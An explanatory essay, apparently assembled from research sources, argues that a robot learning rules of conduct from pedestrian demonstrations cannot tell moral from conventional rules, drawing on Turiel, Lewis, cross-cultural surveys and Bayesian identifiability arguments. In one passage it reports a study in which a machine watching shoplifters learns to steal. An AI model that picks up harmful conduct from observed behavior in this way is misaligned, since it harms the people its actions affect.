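# Why observed behavior cannot reveal whether a rule is moral or merely conventional

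## What a learner sees, and what "moral" and "conventional" mean

The moral/conventional distinction separates rules that people think bind everyone whatever the local practice, such as a ban on hitting, from rules that they think hold only because a group or an authority chose them, such as which side of the road to drive on. Psychologists have studied the distinction since the 1970s, mostly by interviewing children, and philosophers have since drawn on their results. It also matters in a branch of machine learning where a robot or a program learns rules of conduct from records of what people do. These records show which rules people follow, but not whether a rule would lapse if an authority lifted it or would still hold in another country. Two rules that people follow equally well can differ in these respects.

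### A delivery robot and its log

Suppose a company wants a small delivery robot to travel the pavements of one city without hurting or offending anyone. Its engineers film the city's pedestrians for some months and turn the footage into a log, rather than writing out the rules themselves. The log shows three regularities, or patterns in what people do or avoid: people keep right, they greet one another with a handshake, and they do not shove others aside, even when they are late and someone is in the way.

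Each entry in the log pairs a situation with an action. For example, when two walkers approach each other on a narrow pavement, each moves to the right. When an acquaintance comes out of a shop, the walker stops and shakes hands. When a group half blocks a doorway, a courier waits until it clears. Researchers call such a record a demonstration. It lists the situations and actions in order but omits the walkers' reasons and their judgments of what they or others did. Nobody in the footage says that the council could change which side people walk on, or that a shove would be just as bad in Osaka.

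The rule about shoving is also unusual because it appears in the log only as an absence of shoving. People also do not walk backwards or carry ladders to work, and the engineers would not want the robot to treat those actions as forbidden. An absence becomes informative when the missing action would have benefited the person, and much of the technical work on learning rules from behavior starts from this observation.

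### From a log to a reward or a list of bans

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine searches for the behavior with the highest total. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with the behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) traces the idea to work on control systems in the 1960s and describes the version Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed in 2000, in which the machine looks for a reward that makes the observed policy (the rule by which the demonstrator picks actions) optimal. In the robot's city, a reward function that rewards arriving early, staying on the right and shaking hands, and heavily penalizes pushing people, would fit the behavior, but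 so would many others. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits any log, because it makes every policy optimal. IRL methods therefore need extra assumptions to choose among the candidates.

Constraint inference takes the reward as known and infers what the demonstrators treat as off limits. The learner starts with a rough description of what people want, such as reaching their destination quickly, and computes what they would do if nothing were off limits. When they pass up an action that would increase the reward, the learner infers a hidden ban on it.

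A doorway is enough to show the arithmetic. Let pushing through the group be worth 10 to a courier, because the parcel arrives sooner, and let waiting be worth 9. (The two values come from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, who attach them to two paths on a small map.) Scobee and Sastry assume that people are noisily optimal, so that the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its reward. If these are the only two options, and both are open, then

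P(wait) = e⁹ / (e⁹ + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.27.

It isn't surprising to see one courier wait. But if each waits with probability 0.27, the probability that twenty couriers all wait is 0.27 to the twentieth power, or about four in a trillion. If pushing is removed from the options, each courier waits with probability 1, and the whole record also has probability 1, so a ban on pushing explains the record far better than no ban.

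The general method compares every candidate set of bans C in the same way. For N independent demonstrations, the probability of the log under C is the product of the exponentiated rewards of the demonstrated behavior, divided by Z(C) to the power N, where Z(C) is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of everything C allows. The demonstrations and the reward are given, so C can change only Z(C). The best C therefore rules out as much high-reward behavior as possible without banning anything a demonstrator did. Taken alone, this would favor banning every action missing from the log, including ladders. Liu and colleagues call that solution trivial and describe methods that prefer the smallest set of bans that explains the behavior. In larger problems, the learner often works in rounds. It computes the best route under the bans it has so far, compares it with the demonstrated route, marks the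 stretch that people avoided as forbidden, and repeats until the two routes match.

Liu and colleagues point out that the result can be represented by a ban or by a penalty of slightly more than 1 on the first path, which lowers its value from 10 to below 9. In the doorway, a courier who isn't allowed to push behaves the same as one who dislikes pushing slightly more than he values the time it would save.

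Current methods use the same reasoning with more refined techniques. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a way for a robot to learn constraints without having to break them. The program first learns from the demonstrations how actions change the situation nearby. It uses that model to generate behavior that is close to what the demonstrators did but earns a higher reward, and treats this behavior as synthetic examples of violations. A neural network then learns to separate these examples from the real demonstrations, using mathematical conditions that any optimal behavior under a constraint must satisfy. In simulated control tasks, the method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from a fixed set of data. In its main form, it assumes that the reward is known and that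 the demonstrators act optimally, at least locally, and the second assumption is doubtful for pedestrians.

A method of this family would infer three rules from the city's log: avoid the left side of the pavement, do not pass an acquaintance without shaking hands, and do not push through the doorway. It would infer them because walkers avoid the left even when it is sometimes shorter, and give up the time they would save by skipping the handshake or pushing. All three rules have the same form, a set of situation-action pairs that the robot should avoid. The same form can also cover physical limits. In an example from Scobee and Sastry, the learner starts from a generic model of a car and infers that a particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h and never accelerates beyond 4 m/s². The speed limit is a law and the acceleration limit is a fact about the engine, but the learner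 represents both as the same type of constraint. This is harmless for driving the car, but such a list doesn't record whether a rule is moral or conventional, and adding that distinction requires defining the two words first.

### Lewis's account of convention

The most influential definition of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Lewis starts from coordination problems, situations in which people have several ways to fit their actions together for mutual benefit. Two drivers who meet on a road face such a problem. Each cell in the table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second driver's.

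| | Second driver keeps right | Second driver keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Either side will do, so long as both drivers choose the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces Lewis's definition, which has five clauses. Applied to the drivers of one city, it makes keeping right a convention if and only if the following hold whenever two cars meet:

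1. Everyone keeps right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to keep right.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. No driver, for instance, is hoping for a collision.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone keep right, provided that at least all but one do. A driver wants to keep right because the others do, and also wants the last remaining driver to join in.
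5. Everyone would prefer that everyone keep left, provided that at least all but one kept left.

Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. His final version allows occasional exceptions. The fourth clause explains why a convention lasts without anyone to enforce it, since a driver who departs from it while others follow it only makes herself worse off. The fifth makes the convention arbitrary, because another regularity would have served about as well.

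The robot's log is direct evidence for only the first of the five clauses. The second clause is about people's expectations, and the third and fourth are about their preferences. The engineers can at best guess at these from behavior. The fifth is about what people would prefer in a city where everyone keeps left, and the engineers never filmed such a city.

Someone who knows the citizens can still apply the definition to the other two rules. The handshake rule easily meets it, because if everyone had bowed instead, people would have preferred to bow. The alternative to the rule against shoving is that people push aside whoever blocks their way. It is hard to believe that, if nearly all the citizens shoved, each would want the last person who didn't shove to start, since the person who gets shoved gains nothing from it. On any ordinary view of what people want, the rule against shoving fails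 the fifth clause because of what a shove does to the person who receives it.

Philosophers have attacked almost every part of Lewis's definition, and two objections matter for a learner. Margaret Gilbert objected in 1989 that it leaves out the "ought". She argued that if there is a convention about how far apart people stand when they talk, people think that one should stand at that distance. Lewis had already argued that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one acts against everybody else's preferences and can expect reproach. Gilbert replied that a tendency is weaker than the essential link she had in mind. Either way, a pedestrian who scolds a stranger for walking on the left does not show that the rule is moral. Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. He imagined an isolated society whose religion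 teaches that its language is the only possible one. He argued that a convention is arbitrary because of its history and what people could have learned instead. If he is right, a rule may be conventional even if the people who follow it would sincerely deny that it is.

### Turiel's interview

Lewis defined conventions by the structure of people's expectations and preferences. Developmental psychologists instead wanted a way to find out how a given person regards a given rule. Most of them have used a test devised by Elliot Turiel, who drew only occasionally on Lewis and more on philosophers who had tried to define morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he built it to settle a dispute about whether young children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg held that young children treat all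 rules alike, as commands from adults, and Kohlberg thought that for a child under about six "wrong" means little more than "punished". Turiel suspected that children tell the two kinds of rule apart much earlier than Piaget and Kohlberg believed.

He took two criteria from the philosophers. One was that moral judgments apply to everyone in similar circumstances, so a child who thinks it morally wrong to push a schoolmate off a swing should think it equally wrong at a school in another country or a hundred years ago. The other was that institutions cannot cancel a moral obligation, so the push should remain wrong even if the principal announced that no rule forbade it. These became questions about two properties of a rule. A rule is authority-dependent if breaking it would stop being wrong once the relevant authority or group lifted it. A rule is generalizable if breaking it would also be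 wrong in other places and times, including where no such rule exists.

The interview begins with a vignette, a short story about a transgression that a child would recognize. The interviewer asks whether the act is all right, then asks the criterion questions, which test for the two properties. In *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind*, Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012) showed American preschoolers drawings of a child hitting, shoving, teasing or calling names. They asked whether the act would be OK if the teacher didn't see it, if no one had ever told the child that it was wrong, if "all the teachers got together and said that kids could" do it, or if it happened at home or at another school. Finally, they asked whether the child in the picture should get in trouble, and how much. Many versions of the interview also ask why the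 act is wrong.

Turiel and his followers count a judgment as moral if the person calls the act wrong, says it would still be wrong if the authorities allowed it, and says it is wrong in other places and times too. They count it as conventional if the person calls the act wrong but says it would be acceptable if the authorities allowed it, and doesn't extend the judgment to other places and times. Psychologists and philosophers dispute whether people's answers always fit these two patterns. Turiel expected people to explain moral transgressions by citing harm, injustice or rights, in line with his theory that children see for themselves what hitting does to the victim. He expected them to explain conventional transgressions by citing custom, order, authority or punishment.

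"Moral" here contrasts with "non-moral" and does not imply approval. The interview can show that someone holds a rule as a moral prohibition, meaning a ban they think applies whatever the local authority says, but it cannot show that the ban is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, writers in Turiel's tradition have sometimes gone from claiming that people hold a rule as moral to claiming that the rule is correct.

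Many studies used this format from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, and the results overwhelmingly supported Turiel. Children said that hitting another child was wrong, and would be wrong even with permission or in another place, and they usually pointed to the harm. They typically said that wearing pajamas to school, chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name was also wrong, but that the people in charge could allow it and other schools might do things differently. Most children made this distinction by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. Smetana and her co-authors put it at age three, with more reliable answers by four. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* reports the same pattern in three-year-olds, who accept first names if the teacher agrees but reject hitting even if teachers or parents permit it. It also reports that more than 100 studies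 support the claim that preschoolers make genuinely moral judgments.

Most of these interviews used invented stories about acts that the experimenters regarded as clear cases. An early field study gives some assurance that the children's answers are not an artifact of the stories. For *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (1976), Nucci and Turiel sent pairs of investigators into ten preschools around Santa Cruz, California. When a child broke a rule, one investigator recorded the event and the other interviewed a child who had seen it. The investigators classed the child's view as moral if the child thought the act wrong with or without a rule, and as conventional if the child thought it wrong only where a rule was in effect. Separately, a judge who did not know the hypothesis sorted the written descriptions into injustices, such as injury or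 loss, and breaches of social order, such as making a mess. The two classifications agreed for 43 of 46 events. Nucci and Turiel called their results preliminary, and the interviewers asked whether the act would be wrong without a rule but not whether it would be wrong in other places. The study also gives designers of learning machines some evidence on whether teachers respond more strongly to moral offences. In the first four schools, which supplied 98 events, the average intensity of the adults' responses was nearly the same for both kinds, at 1.42 for moral transgressions and 1.45 for conventional ones.

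A four-year-old, then, can usually supply what the robot's log lacks, at least for clear cases, by answering questions about circumstances that may never have occurred. The questions that separate hitting from wearing pajamas keep the act the same and change the standing of the rule: the teachers permit the act, nobody has ever forbidden it, or the child is at a different school. The alternatives that Zhang and colleagues generate vary the act instead and keep the constraint in force. In the robot's city, all three rules were in force on every day of filming. The council never announced that shoving was allowed, and all the filming took place in one country. The question is whether a learner could use conduct recorded under these conditions to work out the answers to interview questions about different ones.

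## Authority dependence and generalizability are two separate properties

In his interview, Turiel asks whether an authority can cancel a rule and whether the rule applies everywhere, then uses the answers to classify it as moral or conventional. This works only if the rules that no authority can cancel are the same ones that apply everywhere. But a rule that no official can cancel may still bind only some people, and someone may have the power to lift a rule that holds everywhere.

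### Two conditional claims

Both properties concern situations that may never arise. Suppose a rule in the robot's city forbids an act that people there consider wrong. Let W(place, rule) be 1 if the act is wrong and 0 if it isn't. In this case, W(city, in force) = 1. The rule is authority-dependent if W(city, lifted) = 0 when nothing else has changed. It is generalizable if W(elsewhere, none) = 1 in similar circumstances. These two values describe different situations, and knowing one doesn't logically determine the other.

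The entries match when an act is wrong only where a rule forbids it, as with walking on the left. Lifting the rule at home then has the same effect as never having had it abroad, so both entries are 0. Both are 1 when neither the rule nor the place makes any difference, which is how most people regard shoving. These two cases explain why people expect the entries to match. The entries differ when the place matters for some reason besides the local rule, such as who lives there, or when an authority's express permission has an effect that the mere absence of a rule does not.

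A rule can also depend on one authority but not on another. The city council can change which side people walk on, but it can't excuse a guest from the host's rule about shoes. A believer may think that God could release her from a fast but that no priest could. A useful question about a rule is therefore whether it would still hold if a particular authority lifted it.

People sometimes say that a rule "generalizes" in the weaker sense that it is also in force elsewhere, which a learner could easily confuse with generalizability. Ships in danger, for instance, begin a radio distress call with the word "Mayday" wherever they are. A captain who makes up her own word does something wrong in any ocean, because rescuers listen for the agreed one. But the states that agreed on "Mayday" could agree on another word, and in a world that had never adopted it, her failure to say it would wrong nobody.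 The rule is therefore in force worldwide but isn't generalizable. Conversely, a ban that only one city has adopted may forbid something that is wrong everywhere.

### Four combinations

Crossing the two properties gives four cells.

| | Wrong elsewhere even without a rule | Not wrong elsewhere without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Still wrong here if the authority lifts the rule** | Shoving people aside | Breaking a religious rule that binds one community |
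| **No longer wrong here if the authority lifts the rule** | Crossing a private garden uninvited | Walking on the left, skipping the handshake, replacing "Mayday" with another word |

In the garden case, the authority is a private person. An owner can open her garden to visitors, and a courier who then cuts across it does nothing wrong. Many people would still object to cutting across a stranger's garden without permission, even in a town with no law or custom about it.

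The evidence for the religious cell comes from Nucci and Turiel's 1993 study of how Christian and Jewish children think about religious rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Orthodox Jewish children judged that breaking various religious rules was wrong independently of authority, but did not generalize the judgment. For example, a child may believe that no rabbi can cancel a dietary law because God gave it to her people, and also that a neighbor of another faith who eats the food does nothing wrong. American college students gave the same mixed answers about disgusting table manners in an experiment by the philosopher Shaun Nichols.

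### Whether "moral" names a real cluster

If such mixed cases were rare, a learner could still do well with one label for both properties. Evidence that a ban would still hold if the council permitted the act would then be good evidence that the ban holds in Osaka too. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for almost twenty years about whether the two properties go together that reliably.

Part of the argument is about whether Turiel can call these judgments "moral", since the philosophers from whom he took his criteria never agreed that a moral judgment must be either universal or independent of institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defense of Turiel that Victor Kumar worked out in 2015, which treats "moral judgment" as the name of a natural kind, like "gold" or "water". To learn what gold is, a chemist starts with samples that seem clearly to be gold, looks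 for properties that most of them share and most other things lack, and proposes that a law of nature ties those properties together. On this defense, Turiel and his colleagues did the same with judgments. They started with judgments about hitting and pajamas, and found that authority independence and generalizability were tied together.

Considerable evidence supports such a cluster. Researchers have found it in toddlers and adults, in several nationalities and religions, and in children with autism. Kumar also holds that a cluster can be lawlike and still have exceptions, so the Orthodox children's answers do not refute him. The evidence is weaker than it seems because nearly all of these studies used harms that children commit in a schoolyard, even one whose participants were psychopathic murderers in prison.

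### Whipping, slavery and spanking

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, looked for harmful acts outside the schoolyard that did not fit the pattern. They advertised a "Four Minute Morality Survey" on the web and analyzed the answers of 1,635 adults, about 84% of whom lived in the United States. Each participant read two versions of one short story. After each version, they answered yes or no to whether the act was OK and rated the behavior from 0 ("Not at all bad") to 9 ("Very bad").

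In one pair, a ship's officer gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on watch. One version is set on an American cargo ship in 2004. The other is set 300 years ago, and participants read that no law forbade whipping then and almost everyone thought it appropriate. Roughly 10% of participants accepted the modern whipping, and about half accepted the old one. Another pair described slavery in ancient Greece and Rome and in the American South. 11% accepted the ancient practice and 7% the American one, a small but statistically significant difference. About nine in ten people rejected slavery in each setting, even though it was an ordinary part of the ancient economy.

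Six other pairs varied whether the act was permitted. In the military pair, a sergeant who trains American commandos threatens and beats them during mock interrogations, leaving injuries that can last a week or more. In one version the Pentagon and his superiors have forbidden this, and in the other they allow it.

| Harmful act | Said it was OK when not prohibited | Said it was OK when prohibited |
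|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Kelly and colleagues concluded that many people do not treat harmful transgressions as authority-independent or general. They also found that the order of the two versions significantly affected answers in all but three scenarios, and said it was unclear how to interpret this.

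The military results have another possible explanation. A sergeant who beats recruits against orders both hurts them and disobeys, and people may object to either. A participant who thinks harsh training is acceptable could condemn only the disobedience, and would drop the objection once the orders allowed the beating. Her answers would not be evidence about a ban on hurting people, because she never held one that covered this case.

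Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009), in *The morality of harm*, had a similar worry and ran a modified replication that also took account of participants' explanations. They reported that when people saw injustice or a violation of rights in a harmful act, they mostly did judge it to be wrong independently of authority and wrong in general. In the replication, only 16% condemned the modern whipping but accepted the old one, compared with 41% in the original data. However, its samples were between a fifth and a sixth of the size.

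Stich, Fessler and Kelly (2009) replied in *On the Morality of Harm* that they had set out to test a simpler claim, that any act people regard as both harmful and a transgression will draw the moral pattern of answers. The new data also counted against that claim. They also distinguished two kinds of rights. Some depend on a country's law, which can change. Fifteen-year-olds in New Zealand then had a right to a driving license if they passed the test, while those in India had to wait until 18. Many people believe that other rights hold everywhere and that no authority can remove them. Someone who condemns an act for violating one of these universal, inalienable rights will, if she is consistent, say that it is wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities allow. The Sousa hypothesis, if true, would then show mainly that people reason consistently, whether or not the act is harmful.

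By this stage the two sides agreed that harm alone does not determine whether a rule is moral or conventional. A learner would also need to know whether people regard the harm as an injustice, and whether they think the right it violates is local or universal.

The whipping data also bear on whether the two properties can be separated, although neither team used them for this purpose. No participant in the 2007 survey answered both the question about permission and the question about the past. But the survey assigned people to stories at random, so the figures that Stich and colleagues give allow a rough bound on how many people would answer the two questions differently. In the original survey, 41% switched from condemning to accepting when the century changed, and 17.5% when an authority gave permission. Suppose the two groups held similar views and the stories were otherwise comparable.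 Even if everyone who would switch for permission would also switch for the century, at least 41 − 17.5 = 23.5% would switch only for the century. The same subtraction in the replication gives 16 − 3 = 13%. These people would treat the ban on whipping as authority-independent but not generalizable, like the religious rules. However, the story set in the past changed public opinion as well as the date, so it is hard to tell which change affected their answers.

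### Seven societies

Harsh discipline may be too easy to justify. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) used acts that are harder to justify: stealing a stranger's money, battering a wife without provocation, injuring a friend over an accident, cheating in a market, spreading a false rumor, bribing a witness, and rape. They interviewed 237 adults among the Tsimane' and Shuar of South America, the Yasawa of Fiji, the Karo Batak of Indonesia and the Sursurunga of Melanesia, and in a Ukrainian village and urban California. An interviewer read each story aloud in the local language, checked that the listener understood it, and asked how good or bad the act was on a five-point scale from "Extremely Bad" to "Extremely Good". The interviewer then asked for the rating again in three altered cases: an appropriate local authority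 had said that the act was "not bad", it had happened long ago, or it had happened far away in another society.

Distance in time and distance in space both reduced condemnation in all seven societies. An authority's approval significantly reduced it in four, with weaker trends in the same direction in the other three. Fessler and his co-authors call this moral parochialism. They argue that it arises because the benefits of condemning others, such as a better reputation and safer cooperation, come mostly from one's own community. A later study in Seoul and Los Angeles, *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, found the same pattern in both cities.

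In *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, Piazza and Sousa (2016) reanalyzed the same data. Among people who first rated an act "bad" or "extremely bad", between 77% and 98% of later answers stayed in those two categories, depending on the society and the question. The share of answers that stayed the same or became harsher ranged from 56% to 83%. Piazza and Sousa suspected that some of the people whose judgments softened had changed their view of the facts. If an elder says that it was not bad for a man to hit his wife, a listener may assume that the elder knows something the story left out.

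Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* that they had predicted weaker condemnation, not approval. Averaged over the societies, more than four times as many people softened their judgment as hardened it when an authority approved, more than nine times as many when the act was long ago, and more than eleven times as many when it was far away. When they reduced the scale to "wrong" and "not wrong", the pattern still held in six of the seven societies. These ratios are hard to reconcile with Piazza and Sousa's count. Among answers that still rated the act bad, they found that 16% became milder and 10% harsher, and adding the people who stopped rating it bad would not raise the ratio to nine or eleven.

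Authority dependence and generalizability both concern whether an act would be wrong, not how strongly people would condemn it. Someone who moves a distant theft from "extremely bad" to "bad" still thinks that theft is wrong there. By this measure, in most answers from every society studied, participants treated bans on theft, battery and rape as both authority-independent and generalizable. But the minority is too large to ignore. Among the Tsimane', participants no longer called the act bad in 23% of answers about the distant past. Some may have been reporting what people in the past would have thought, which Fessler and colleagues consider unlikely but do not rule out.

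Later experiments in *Folk Moral Objectivism* gave the emphasis on injustice some support. People judged harmful acts to be objectively and universally wrong much more often when the acts involved injustice. So the cluster looks fairly strong for harms that people consider unjust and much weaker for harms they think discipline or training might justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the success of the natural-kind defense "very much an open question".

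### Faculties, grounds and sanctions

If people had a separate faculty for moral judgment, it might fail while the rest of their reasoning stayed intact. The psychologist James Blair reported such a failure in 1995, in a study where ten psychopathic offenders responded to moral and conventional transgressions in the same way, while ten other offenders told them apart. But when Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 offenders a version of the task that focused on authority independence, in 2012, total psychopathy scores did not predict performance. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, surveys this and other work and concludes that moral judgment is not a distinctive kind of judgment and has no identifiable process of its own. He accepts that people regard some norms as more important than others, but thinks this probably depends more on the context in which they consider a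 norm than on its content. If he is right, there is much less reason to use the single label, but the two conditional questions remain useful, because a person can say whether shoving would be wrong with the council's permission whatever brain process produces the answer.

Nicholas Southwood (2011) thinks moral and conventional judgments do differ in kind, and that the difference lies in their grounds rather than their content. According to Sackris, Southwood finds earlier philosophical attempts to draw the line unsuccessful and looks instead at how people justify their judgments. For example, two walkers may agree that nobody should walk on the left side of a certain street, one because everyone there keeps right, and the other because trams pass close to the left curb and a stumbling pedestrian could cause a crash. Only the first has a reason to change her mind if everyone moves to the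 left. Grounds like these would explain why a rule has its status, and a learner that knew them could often work out both properties, but the robot's log records only that both walkers stay on the right.

*A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Leibo et al., 2024) explains norms by a community's conventional patterns of sanctioning, which are roughly its shared habits of approving some acts and disapproving of others. This can explain a rule against shoving as easily as a rule against walking on the left, because a community can disapprove of both acts, but it doesn't follow that the two rules have the same status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turiel's followers deliberately leave punishment out of their criteria because people often punish moral and conventional transgressions alike. Two rules could have identical patterns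 of sanctions and still differ in what people would think of breaking them if the sanctions stopped.

### What people believe about a rule, and what a learner should estimate

The surveys, like Turiel's interview, measure what status people think a rule has, not whether they are right. A participant who accepts whipping on an eighteenth-century ship doesn't regard the ban on whipping as generalizable. She may be mistaken, or she may be right if relativists such as Gilbert Harman are correct that some moral rules don't apply to every culture or period. People can also mistakenly regard a rule as generalizable, as in Burge's example of an isolated society that took its own language to be the only possible one.

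A robot trained on a community can therefore aim to learn how that community views its rules. Its designers need a separate argument to conclude from that view what the robot ought to do, and they should not treat the word "moral" as that argument.

For that more modest aim, the learner should estimate authority dependence and generalizability separately. A single label, moral or conventional, would work for the three rules in the robot's log, because the rule against shoving applies everywhere and doesn't depend on authority, while keeping right and the handshake are local and do depend on it. The label fails for the ban on crossing gardens, which applies across towns but can be lifted by the owner. A robot that labels the ban moral will refuse to take the path even when the owner invites it. If it labels the ban conventional, it will cut across gardens in any town where it knows of no rule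 against doing so.

A learner with two variables can still relate them by assigning a probability to each of the four cells, so that evidence about one property shifts its estimate of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts with 45% in each of the two matching cells and 5% in each of the mixed ones. The probability that a rule is generalizable is then 50%. Learning that the rule is authority-independent raises this to 45/(45 + 5), or 90%. With a single label it would rise to 100%, and the learner could not represent a dietary law that no rabbi can lift but that non-Jewish families are free to ignore. The surveys suggest that the right probabilities will depend on the kind of harm and on whom the learner asks.

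## Why demonstrations from one community cannot identify a rule's status

The log shows that people in this city don't shove, but it provides no evidence about the rule's status, meaning whether the rule depends on authority and whether it generalizes. If the robot's designers gave each of the four combinations a starting probability, the log would not correct their guesses, however long the engineers filmed.

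### The argument

Take the rule against shoving and, to begin with, only two hypotheses about how the citizens regard it. On the moral hypothesis, they think that shoving would still be wrong if the council allowed it, and that it is wrong even in places that have never banned it. On the conventional hypothesis, they think neither. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The two hypotheses disagree only about situations in which no ban on shoving is in force, either because an authority has lifted it or because the place never had one.
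2. Every demonstration in the log comes from a situation in which the ban is in force.
3. While the ban is in force, the citizens behave the same way under either hypothesis.
4. The log is therefore equally probable under both hypotheses and gives the learner no reason to prefer one.

The last step uses Bayes' rule. A learner starts with prior odds on two hypotheses and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same.

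Suppose the log contains 500 occasions on which a walker could have saved time by shoving. People are not perfect, so let them slip and shove 1% of the time, however they regard the ban. If the log shows five shoves, its probability under the moral hypothesis is

P(five shoves) = C(500, 5) × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴⁹⁵ ≈ 0.176,

where C(500, 5) is the number of ways to choose five occasions out of 500. Under the conventional hypothesis the slip rate is the same, so the probability is also 0.176. A learner that gave each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 beforehand now computes

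P(moral | log) = (0.5 × 0.176) / (0.5 × 0.176 + 0.5 × 0.176) = 0.5.

If the engineers film for a hundred times as long, they might record 50,000 occasions and 500 shoves. That count has a probability of about 0.018 under either hypothesis, and the learner's answer is again 0.5. The extra footage improves its estimate of how often people shove, reducing the standard error from about 0.4 percentage points to about 0.04, but provides no evidence about what they would think of shoving if the council allowed it. A learner that starts at 0.8 stays there, and one that starts with 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% in the four cells keeps those figures.

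Statisticians call a hypothesis identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. The rule's status is not identifiable from this log because the condition that would decide it, whether the council has lifted the ban, never varies. Likewise, a doctor who gives every patient the same drug cannot learn from their recoveries how many would have recovered without it. Let L be 1 when the council has lifted the ban and 0 otherwise, and suppose the log-odds of a shove are a + bL. Every entry in the log has L = 0, so bL is always zero. The entries determine a, but every value of b, the effect of lifting the ban, fits them equally well.

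Constraint inference worked at the doorway because "no ban" and "ban" predict different behavior there. But a reward function that always subtracts 2 for a shove and one that subtracts 2 only while a ban is in force assign the same total reward to everything in the log. This is an example of a wider ambiguity in learned rewards, and researchers have proved several theorems about it.

### Present reasons and temporary exceptions

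A glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, but a glassmaker can recognize a fragile glass without dropping it because she knows the material. A rule's status might be similar, because it depends on present facts about people, such as whether a walker keeps right because everyone else does or because he is afraid of the trams. So the argument fails if the learner can detect people's present reasons from what they do while the rule is in force, even if the two hypotheses disagree only about situations nobody filmed.

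A real city also makes exceptions to its rules. When a water main bursts, a police officer may wave everyone to the left, and they go left. If the log records the officer's signal as part of the situation, it shows people's behavior changing when an authority suspended the rule. This is some evidence that keeping right depends on authority, although the walkers may have gone left only because the right side was flooded. The log is unlikely to contain a similar exception to the ban on shoving, since officials rarely have a reason to permit shoving. Footage from several cities would also make the condition vary, but it raises other problems.

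### Strictness and cost

The easiest premise to doubt is that people behave the same way whether a rule is moral or conventional. They might break moral rules less often than conventional ones, or give up more to keep them. The log would then contain information about the rule's status.

Suppose a designer builds this idea into the learner by assuming that people slip and break a ban 0.5% of the time if they regard it as moral and 2% of the time if they regard it as conventional. Five shoves in 500 are then about 1.8 times as probable under the moral hypothesis, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.64. With 500 shoves in 50,000, the ratio is more than 10²⁵ to one, and the probability that the ban is moral becomes practically 1.

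But the certainty comes from the assumed slip rates, and driving on the right shows why they are a bad assumption. *The emergence of human prosociality* lists the side of the street, greetings and dress among the norms that are arbitrary and could have been different. Yet drivers keep to the correct side almost without exception. If the engineers filmed 50,000 cars and none was on the wrong side, the designer's assumption would favor the moral hypothesis by about 10³³⁰ to one. The robot would be more certain that driving on the left is wrong, even in London, than that shoving is wrong. Drivers are this strict because anyone on the wrong side may die. By contrast, people break promises fairly often, but few would say that a council could make this acceptable.

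The designer could estimate the slip rates from a set of rules whose status she already knew, instead of assuming them. If people broke the moral rules in that set less often, then how strictly they followed a new rule would be some evidence of its status. But she would have had to learn the status of the rules in the set from interviews or another source, because demonstrations alone could not have shown it.

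How much people will put up with to follow a rule is not much better as a guide to its status. A driver who misses her exit will go on for ten kilometers rather than break a convention by reversing along the motorway. People also follow rules to avoid punishment. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a simulated shop with a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the shopper. A shopper who leaves without paying risks a penalty of 100 if the staff catch her. Leaving aside a small charge for time spent in the shop, buying is worth 60 − 30 = 30. Stealing is worth 60 − 100q, where q is the probability that the staff catch her, so it is worth more than buying whenever q is below 0.3. The paper uses the shop to show that a machine that watches thieves will learn to steal. The example also shows that paying reveals little about a shopper's view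 of theft. If q is 0.4, stealing is worth only 20, so even a shopper with no objection to theft will pay.

When two rules conflict, people's behavior does show which one they put first. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes a program that takes a list of norms and a record of how an agent acts when it can't fully satisfy them all. The program searches for the weights, adding up to 1, that best explain the agent's choices. In the paper's test, the agent moves around a grid of nine cells, where it should spend as much time as possible in one corner and avoid a cell that lies on the direct route there. If walkers in the robot's city step to the left rather than knock someone over, a similar program might give the rule against shoving more weight than the rule to keep right.

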